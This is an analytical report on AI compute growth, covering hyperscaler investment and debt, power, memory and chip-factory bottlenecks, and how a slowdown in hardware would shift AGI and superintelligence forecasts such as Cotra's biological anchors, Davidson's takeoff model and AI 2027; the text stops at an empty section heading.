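Until recently the largest companies could pay for all this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, the four took in $402 billion in cash from their operations and invested $257 billion. In the same months of 2026 they took in $498 billion and invested $497 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Investment had grown by 93%, while cash from operations had grown by 24%.

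In the third quarter of 2026, the largest operators together invested more cash than their operations brought in, as Epoch AI had projected in June. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

The companies have turned to other sources of money. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. When chip-makers help finance their customers, a fall in demand would reduce their sales and could also cause losses on the financing. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling shares in its 2026 financial year.

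Moody's estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026. They had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet started. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that Moody's thinks most of these companies can borrow more, but that a growing share of the risk is moving to banks and private lenders. JPMorgan expects companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in 2027, compared with $368 billion in 2026.

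Investors have become less patient. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13%. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the boom could end much sooner than planned. He points out that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have paid higher interest relative to government bonds since October, and that insuring Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt against default has become more expensive.

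Moody's sees little risk of cuts in 2027, because the companies have already committed much of the money. "The risk of investing too little outweighs the risk of investing too much," its analyst Sean Hwang said of their decisions, in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026). Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its computing and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Wood may still be right about later years, when companies will need new loans for projects they haven't yet signed.

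Growth after 2027 therefore depends on sales to customers. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 103% at Google's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 39% at Amazon's. But cloud revenue includes much besides AI, and some of it comes from AI developers spending investors' money.

Dettmers calls the build-out reasonable because so many people use AI, but describes how it could still go wrong. Large models are cheap to run only with many chips and enough users to keep them busy. If better software let small companies run open models just as cheaply, or on Huawei's chips, the big data centres would lose much of their advantage and value. Lower returns for investors could then stop the spending even while computers kept improving.

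### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, but developers often have to wait for it. Epoch AI compares the power that AI chips use worldwide, tens of gigawatts, to the consumption of New York State. The largest sites have reached about one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The remaining growth of about 1.4-fold a year comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

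Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European cities, according to Key4biz. Many American projects plan to generate their own power instead, which lets them start sooner but means they have to buy turbines or other generators and find fuel. Moody's expects shortages of power and chips to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build than their owners planned.

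There are already signs of delay. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The cut was less than 3% of a $175 billion plan.

### Memory, factories and packaging

Memory was the tightest constraint in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the servers around them also need ordinary memory. Hwang said that all year Samsung and SK Hynix had been unable to supply as much of either as the largest data-centre operators wanted, and that the operators would otherwise have invested more. Key4biz reports that customers have already booked almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028.

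The shortage has been profitable for memory makers. Korea Investors Service, a credit-rating company, expects Samsung and SK Hynix to earn nearly 200 trillion won ($152 billion) in operating profit in 2027 even if AI investment slows, up from less than 50 trillion in 2025. Part of the rise in capital expenditure therefore pays for higher prices, not more computing. High profits also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so memory could get cheaper again, but probably not before the existing bookings run out.

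TSMC makes most of the processors and packages them with the memory, and a shortage at either stage holds up the finished chip. TSMC can raise output at an existing factory in about two years, since the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install and tune them. A new advanced factory takes four or five years, including permits, so any new factory that adds much to supply before 2030 must already be in planning or under construction.

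Chip factories were still able to increase production in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also faster. One company can grow this quickly by taking factory capacity that others would have used, so the world's total supply of chips doesn't rise as fast.

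According to the same page, the capacity to run AI agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and the links between chips, which improved more than arithmetic did. Growth measured in FLOP/s can therefore understate how much more AI companies can offer their users.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

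| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The last constraint is that training happens in sequential steps, each of which takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Training compute was then growing about 4-fold a year, and Epoch AI thought this growth could continue until 2030 if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

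Two years later the forecast looks sound. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much computation as Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025, so reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI expected that a single site could have one to five gigawatts by 2030, and the first sites have already reached about one. If the largest site's power keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass five gigawatts in 2028. The 2024 analysis also named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacles to making more chips, and memory did become the bottleneck. The companies have been willing to spend the money so far.

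### Longer waits between investments

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, were more pessimistic. They expected growth in computing to slow because larger projects have longer lead times (the time between deciding on a project and having it in use).

| Investment by one company | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
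| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho think investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because nobody knows how much money larger models will earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024, investors and chip-makers didn't take the figure seriously. Investors prefer to pay for one stage, see what it earns and then decide about the next. Lead times wouldn't matter much if investors paid for everything at once, but when they pay in stages, each result takes longer to arrive as the stages get larger.

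Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had around $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A simplified calculation shows how such a small change can cost five years:

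1. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps.
2. At 2.2-fold a year, this takes 5.3 years.
3. Suppose that the lead time is one year at the start. It rises by 1.8 years, to 2.8, so it averages 1.9.
4. If each round of investment has to wait for the last one, the rounds take 1.9 times as long on average.
5. The whole increase then takes 5.3 × 1.9, or about ten years.

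The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Edelman and Ho say that each tenfold increase might add only four months, and in the same sentence they give their main estimate as eight months instead of a year. With four months, the same calculation gives about seven years, which would bring the date forward to 2032. They also say the wait could be shorter if companies apply for permits before they have the money, or if a government pays for everything in advance. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

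Their model applies to all the computing power a company owns. They expected training compute to keep growing 5-fold a year for another one or two years, because companies could move chips from other work to training.

Data from 2026 support the claim that larger sites take longer. The dates below come from Epoch AI, which tracks construction with satellite images and permits. Capacities are in H100 equivalents.

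| Site | First recorded, with no working chips | Reaches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2025 | 1.5 million by November 2026 | 21 months |
| Goodnight (Google) | May 2025 | 2.0 million in October 2027 (planned) | 28 months |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | January 2025 | 3.5 million in November 2027 (planned) | 34 months |
| Hyperion (Meta) | December 2024 | 3.7 million in January 2028 (planned) | 36 months |

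The planned sites also fall behind the trend. If the record doubled every seven months, it would reach about 5 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, compared with 3.7 million for Hyperion. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record doubles only about every 11 months. Someone could still build a larger site by then, but most sites of that size would already be visible from above.

But the longest waits have turned out shorter than Edelman and Ho feared. They wrote that Meta expected to finish Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, and much of it now looks likely to be running by early 2028. Companies have also committed to new stages before earlier ones paid off, signing $1 trillion of leases on data centres that aren't yet in use. The investors who sold Alphabet's shares in October, though, behaved more as the model assumes.

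### Have the predicted slowdowns begun?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his essays on AI and compute. His argument is about how much AI improves for a given amount of compute. Since 2024, developers have gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used charts OpenAI had published for one of its models to compare reinforcement learning with letting the model think longer about each question. Raising the score on a mathematics exam from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute through longer thinking and about 10,000 times as much through reinforcement learning.

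Developers could afford such increases because they started with very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. By mid-2025, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of Grok 4's training. Another tenfold increase from there would make the total 5.5 times as large. Developers can also have models generate longer reasoning before they answer, but then every answer costs more.

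Ord's arithmetic is sound, but he assumes that reinforcement learning will stay as inefficient as it was in those charts, which describe one early model. The slowdown he predicts has not appeared in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster in October than before, and did not think faster growth in compute was the reason. But his prediction starts in 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

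Dettmers set a closer deadline in December 2025, of one or two years. In the year since, the largest data centre has grown from about 470,000 H100 equivalents to 1.5 million, so one year was clearly too short. Two years would end in December 2027, and companies have already ordered much of what they plan to install by then. A financial crisis could still stop them, but the cause he gave was physical.

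Chip sales are the most obvious evidence for a slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But 2023 was unusual, because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and sales started the year at under $4 billion a quarter. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chip, for which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026. The drop from 6-fold to 2.5-fold doesn't count as a successful prediction by Dettmers or by Edelman and Ho, because it happened before they wrote.

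Spending forecasts point to a clearer slowdown. If spending grows 1.4-fold in 2027 and chips improve at the recent rate, the computing power sold will grow about 2.1-fold. If spending then levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, the computing power sold will grow only as fast as chips improve, or about 1.5-fold. Total computing power in use would still grow by roughly 80% that year, because companies would add the new chips to those they already had.

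## What forecasts of advanced AI assume about hardware

Slower growth in computing from 2027 or 2028 would undermine some forecasts of AGI and superintelligence far more than others. The oldest forecasts depend almost entirely on the price of computing, while the newest depend mostly on software and have dates so near that companies have already ordered much of the hardware needed.

### When an exponential trend can be extended

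A trend is a reasonable guide if similar trends have usually continued. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They repeatedly picked a past year, forecast later costs from the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

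Their basic model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Each shock permanently shifts the cost, so errors build up. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is:

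K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging μ. The second term is larger when τ exceeds m, meaning the forecaster extends a trend for longer than it has been observed.

Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years, during which the cost of a transistor fell by 39% a year (μ = −0.50), and K was 0.24. The table shows the formula's results for a forecaster who knows the whole record and for one who knows only five yearly changes.

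| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, long record | Typical error, short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9-fold | 30-fold |

Farmer and Lafond report that the formula worked well across technologies once they allowed for runs of good and bad years, which make the errors larger. But they started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known which ones to leave out.

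The cost of transistors later fell much more slowly than its earlier trend of 39% a year. At that rate, it would have fallen about 3,000-fold between 2004 and 2020, but Khan and Mann's estimates for a chip with a fixed number of transistors show a fall of about tenfold. Their estimates cover only logic chips, but that can hardly explain a 300-fold error when the formula gives a typical error of 3.3-fold.

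The same method gives a rough forecast for GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew by 41% a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow 31-fold over the next ten years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also less predictable, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.28 for GPUs. The typical error is then a little over threefold, so the gain would probably be between 10-fold and 100-fold. A complete halt sounds very unlikely because it would be about three typical errors below the forecast on a logarithmic scale, but the transistor forecast missed by almost five typical errors.

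Under Wright's law, the main alternative to extrapolating over time, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. That makes sense if production grows exponentially, because the two methods then give nearly the same forecast. If spending on chips levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower progress than extrapolating over time.

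A common objection to all such forecasts is that a long exponential trend is often a series of S-curves, each flattening as one technology reaches its limit. The forum essay *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how computing moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The energies of particle accelerators also grew through a succession of technologies, until Congress cancelled the next machine. Extending the overall trend therefore assumes that an affordable successor will be ready each time.

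Computing has moved to a successor technology four times, which is encouraging but a small sample. No replacement for the integrated circuit is close to running large AI models. But designers have already made smaller shifts within integrated circuits, such as turning to GPUs when improvement in ordinary processors slowed. According to the essay, such shifts are most likely where demand is large enough to pay for specialized chips, as it is for AI.

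### Moravec and Kurzweil

The earliest hardware-based forecasts compared computers with the brain. If the brain performs B operations a second, a given sum buys C operations a second today, and that figure grows g-fold a year, the wait is:

years = log(B/C) / log g

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s.

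Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions about hardware can be checked against graphics cards:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | What graphics cards achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million by 2010 | About $4,000 of cards in 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 by 2030 | One $700 card in 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 by about 2020 | About 10¹⁴ at 16 bits from a $700 card in 2020 |
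| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10²⁶ | $1,000 by 2045 | Just under 10¹⁵ at 4 bits from a $1,000 card in 2025 |

The comparison favours the graphics cards, which do one kind of arithmetic very fast, whereas Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. Even so, he was too pessimistic about hardware. He was also far too optimistic about AGI, because matching his estimate of the brain's computing power was not enough to produce it.

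Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware by a factor of more than 100. His date for AGI, 2029, could still be right, because a developer doesn't need a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000. About ten H100s provide 2 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second. His forecast for 2045 is less plausible, because computing per dollar would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year for twenty years, compared with Epoch AI's recent estimate of 1.49-fold.

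*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this approach with a "surprisingly good track record" compared with other predictions made at the time. That is fair for the predicted dates in the late 2020s, but those dates haven't passed yet, and Moravec's first predicted date was wrong.

The method is also very sensitive to B, the estimate of the brain's computing speed. A tenfold error in B moves the date by 3.3 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by almost nine years if it grows 30% a year. Estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at 30% growth the lowest and highest give dates 35 years apart.

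### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the single brain estimate with a range of possibilities. Her 2020 report forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute needed to train such a system using four biological comparisons, or anchors: the computation in a human lifetime and in all of evolution, the power of the brain, and the information in the genome. The lifetime and evolution estimates alone range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

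She then estimated what a developer could afford in each year:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithms

Each factor grows exponentially at first and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes her assumptions:

| Factor | Growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | A million times the 2020 level, reached by 2100 |
| Spending on one training run | Starts at about $1 million for the largest published run | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
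| Algorithms | The compute needed halves every 2 to 3 years | A gain of 10-fold to 100,000-fold |

In 2020, 1% of American GDP was about $210 billion, or 200,000 times the starting budget. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore supply between 37% and 49% of all the growth the model allows. That is well above the quarter they have supplied recently, so Cotra's model depends more on better chips in the long run than AI has so far.

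But Cotra expected most of the improvement to come from sources other than Moore's law. She listed gains that would multiply FLOP per dollar by about 144 in twenty years. Smaller transistors would contribute a factor of 3, designing chips for AI a factor of 6, and lower prices a factor of 8. She expected prices to fall partly because slower improvement in chips would let manufacturers spread their research costs over longer production runs. Lower prices would then partly offset the slowdown. So far, however, Nvidia's launch prices have risen.

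Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050, and her own median was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra as saying her hardware price estimates were the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

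Cotra's assumptions about hardware progress have held up well. By Epoch AI's measure, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and its GB200 in late 2024, compared with the 3.5-fold rise that Cotra's doubling time implies. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown faster than she assumed.

Cotra's large error was in software. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and hardware but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress because she expected transformative AI to be harder to optimize for than a simple benchmark.

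Over six years, growth of 200% a year produces a total 150 times larger than growth of 30% a year. At the pace Cotra assumes, chips would take 18 years to improve by that much. The 200% figure is uncertain, but even an error half as large on a logarithmic scale would equal nine years of chip progress.

If the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow about 48-fold between 2026 and 2040. If chips stopped improving in 2026, a developer in 2040 would get about 1/48 as much computation per dollar as forecast. Algorithms would need about 14 years to make up the difference at the pace Cotra assumed, but only three and a half if they improved threefold a year.

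In 2023, Epoch AI published a model with the same three factors but a different way of estimating the compute required. It used a scaling law to estimate when a human judge could no longer tell an AI's writing from an expert's, even after reading something as long as a scientific paper. Its default settings gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

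That model makes the unusual assumption that a GPU stays in use for 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in performance. Owners therefore replace their GPUs after three years if growth is 30%, but keep them for 12 if growth stops. Each dollar then buys four times as much computation over the life of the chip, which is about the same gain as five more years of 30% growth would have brought.

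This rule exaggerates the benefit of using chips for longer when it implies that a halt in 2026 would do little harm to a forecast for 2029. A training run lasts months, and a GPU that will still be working in 12 years doesn't do any more arithmetic this year. Longer use would lower the yearly cost of renting chips, but only if they last that long and investors are willing to wait for their money.

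### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra and Epoch AI extrapolated hardware progress from past trends. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, hardware progress instead depends on research. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, the share of these tasks that AI can do rises from 20% to eventually 100%, which adds to the research effort.

The model uses an ideas production function like Jones's to convert research effort into progress. If β is 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' value for chips, transistor counts grow five times as fast as research effort.

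If β has since doubled to 0.4, the growth in research effort that used to double transistor counts every two years would now double them every four. Chip progress in such a model also slows if companies stop expanding their research, and speeds up if AI does the research. It stops only if the modeller adds a physical limit or the research stops.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that uses the same approach, gives 2034.

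### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes its timeline, in which AI agents become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

AI 2027 made a modest assumption about hardware, one that doesn't need any acceleration in chips. A supplement to the scenario projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by December 2027. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million by the end of 2025. If the total stock grows 2.3-fold a year, as the stock of Nvidia computing has since 2019, it will reach about 80 million by the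 end of 2027. The supplement's projection may therefore prove slightly too high.

The group replaced its forecasting method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which works in three stages:

1. It estimates when AI will be able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The group calls this an automated coder.
2. It estimates how long AI then takes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AI that does is a superhuman AI researcher, and can do AI research without people.
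3. It estimates how quickly such an AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

Effective compute drives all three stages. The model's creators don't assume that compute will keep growing at its recent rate after 2027. They see a "significant chance" that growth will slow soon as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and hiring. Unlike Davidson, they leave out AI's effect on chip research and manufacturing. In most of their simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

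To find out how much effective compute an automated coder needs, the group at first extrapolated METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplified version needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo gave these estimates in August:

- The current uplift is 2, so programmers work twice as fast with AI.
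- The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as Anthropic's surveys of its own employees suggest, the date is November 2027. If it doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030. The calculation doesn't include chips, but a constant doubling time assumes that whatever has driven the growth, including more computing power, will continue.

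The group has often changed its dates. The first three rows of the table give medians for the automated coder. The April row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
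| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The change in the last row is larger than it seems, because a superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced system than an automated coder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made this change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

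Several simple extrapolations dated the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave an earlier median, February 2027, when the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. But in August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November, so the February date comes from a small and unusual part of the model's results. The dates moved later when the group kept only simulations that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

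The evidence comes from one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI and Google also suggest slower progress than the group expects.

Hardware matters little to the dates in 2027, but much more if those dates turn out wrong. In some simulations, the intelligence explosion fizzles out and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers get more computing power. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. In the other 40% of cases, AI developers would depend on the chips they could buy several years later. His August forecast gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

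### Extrapolating time horizons and revenue

Some forecasts simply extend a trend in what AI can do. If the time horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H × 2^(t/d)

A horizon of 16 hours would have to double 3.4 times to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. That would take two years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and just over one year at the four-month rate in its November 2026 update.

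The formula contains no term for hardware, but the data behind it come from years in which training compute grew by a factor of four to five annually. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend therefore assumes either that compute will keep growing at that rate or that something else will make up for slower growth. Since most of the growth in compute came from higher spending, the unstated assumption is mainly that spending will keep rising.

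Revenue forecasts work in the same way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the world economy's current annual output. If the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year, revenue per unit of computing would have to grow 1.6-fold a year, or about 20-fold over six years. The group gives this method some weight but acknowledges that growth eventually levelled off in every earlier technology industry.

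### Surveys and forecasting panels

Survey respondents give a date without giving a model, so nobody can change an assumption about chips and recalculate the answer. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Their answers also changed a great deal when they were asked for the probability of AGI by a given year instead of the year by which AGI would have a given probability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes this as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the question. In late 2025, a combined forecast from prediction markets and forecasting sites gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

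One panel forecast hardware separately. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and 89 experts about the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the progress of algorithms. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had produced much earlier dates. By 2023, new data had shown some of the superforecasters' forecasts to be inaccurate.

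The superforecasters themselves expected even slower progress. Their median forecast gave a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2100, a common sign of transformative AI, compared with 19% for the experts. Their expectations differed so much from the model's output that their doubts about AI must have come from something other than chip prices and training budgets.

People who follow AI closely have also moved their forecasts earlier without publishing a model. Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones. Six years earlier, her median forecast was 2050.

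### If chips stopped improving

The table assumes that performance per dollar stays at its level of late 2026 while spending and software continue to grow.

| Forecast | Date | Effect of a halt in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1999) | AGI in 2040 | Survives: computers already exceed his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | AGI in 2029 | Survives: developers can already afford his estimate of the brain |
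| Kurzweil | 10²⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2045 | Fails |
| Cotra (2022) | Transformative AI in 2040 | Shifts by 3 to 14 years, depending on algorithms |
| Epoch AI (2023) | Transformative AI in 2029 | Survives, if owners use their chips for longer |
| Davidson, updated | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Shifts, by less if software research speeds up |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Survives, but later dates shift if 2027 is wrong |
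| Time-horizon trend | A month-long task in one to two years | Shifts slightly, because spending supplies most of the growth in compute |
| 2023 survey of AI academics | AGI in 2047 or 2116 | Unknown: the answers include no assumption about chips |

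## What happens to a forecast when compute grows more slowly

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled how the time-horizon trend would change if compute grew more slowly. Using OpenAI's spending plans at the time, they projected that AI would manage month-long tasks four to seven years later than the trend suggests. The length of the delay depends on a disputed assumption about where better methods come from. Time horizons have also grown faster since then than they did in the paper's data.

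### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better methods multiply it. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation is the ideas production function, with the compute used for experiments, E, in place of scientists (∝ means "is proportional to"):

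dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If E grows steadily, A soon grows λ/β times as fast, as in Jones's version. Combining the two equations gives:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research computing, C and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes:

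growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that s was constant. If s stays constant, slower growth in compute slows the growth of the time horizon in the same proportion.

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows twofold a year, doubling every 12 months, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months. After 28 months, the time horizon has grown fourfold instead of 16-fold.

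The same rule applies to the recent growth in training compute. About three-quarters of that growth came from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

| What happens next | Growth in compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5.2-fold | 7 months |
| Chips stop improving | 3.5-fold | 9 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | 29 months |

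So even if Dettmers were right that chips have stopped improving, the doubling time would lengthen by only about two months as long as investors kept increasing their spending at the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and take λ/β = 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, almost half of the growth in the time horizon comes from better methods, which in the model depend entirely on experimental compute. Accounting for human researchers changes the result only a little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model leaves out AI that does research itself, which could improve methods without more compute.

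The historical data can't confirm that compute causes better methods. Compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the time horizon would have followed the same path if methods had improved with time alone. The two explanations would lead to different time horizons only once compute growth slowed.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

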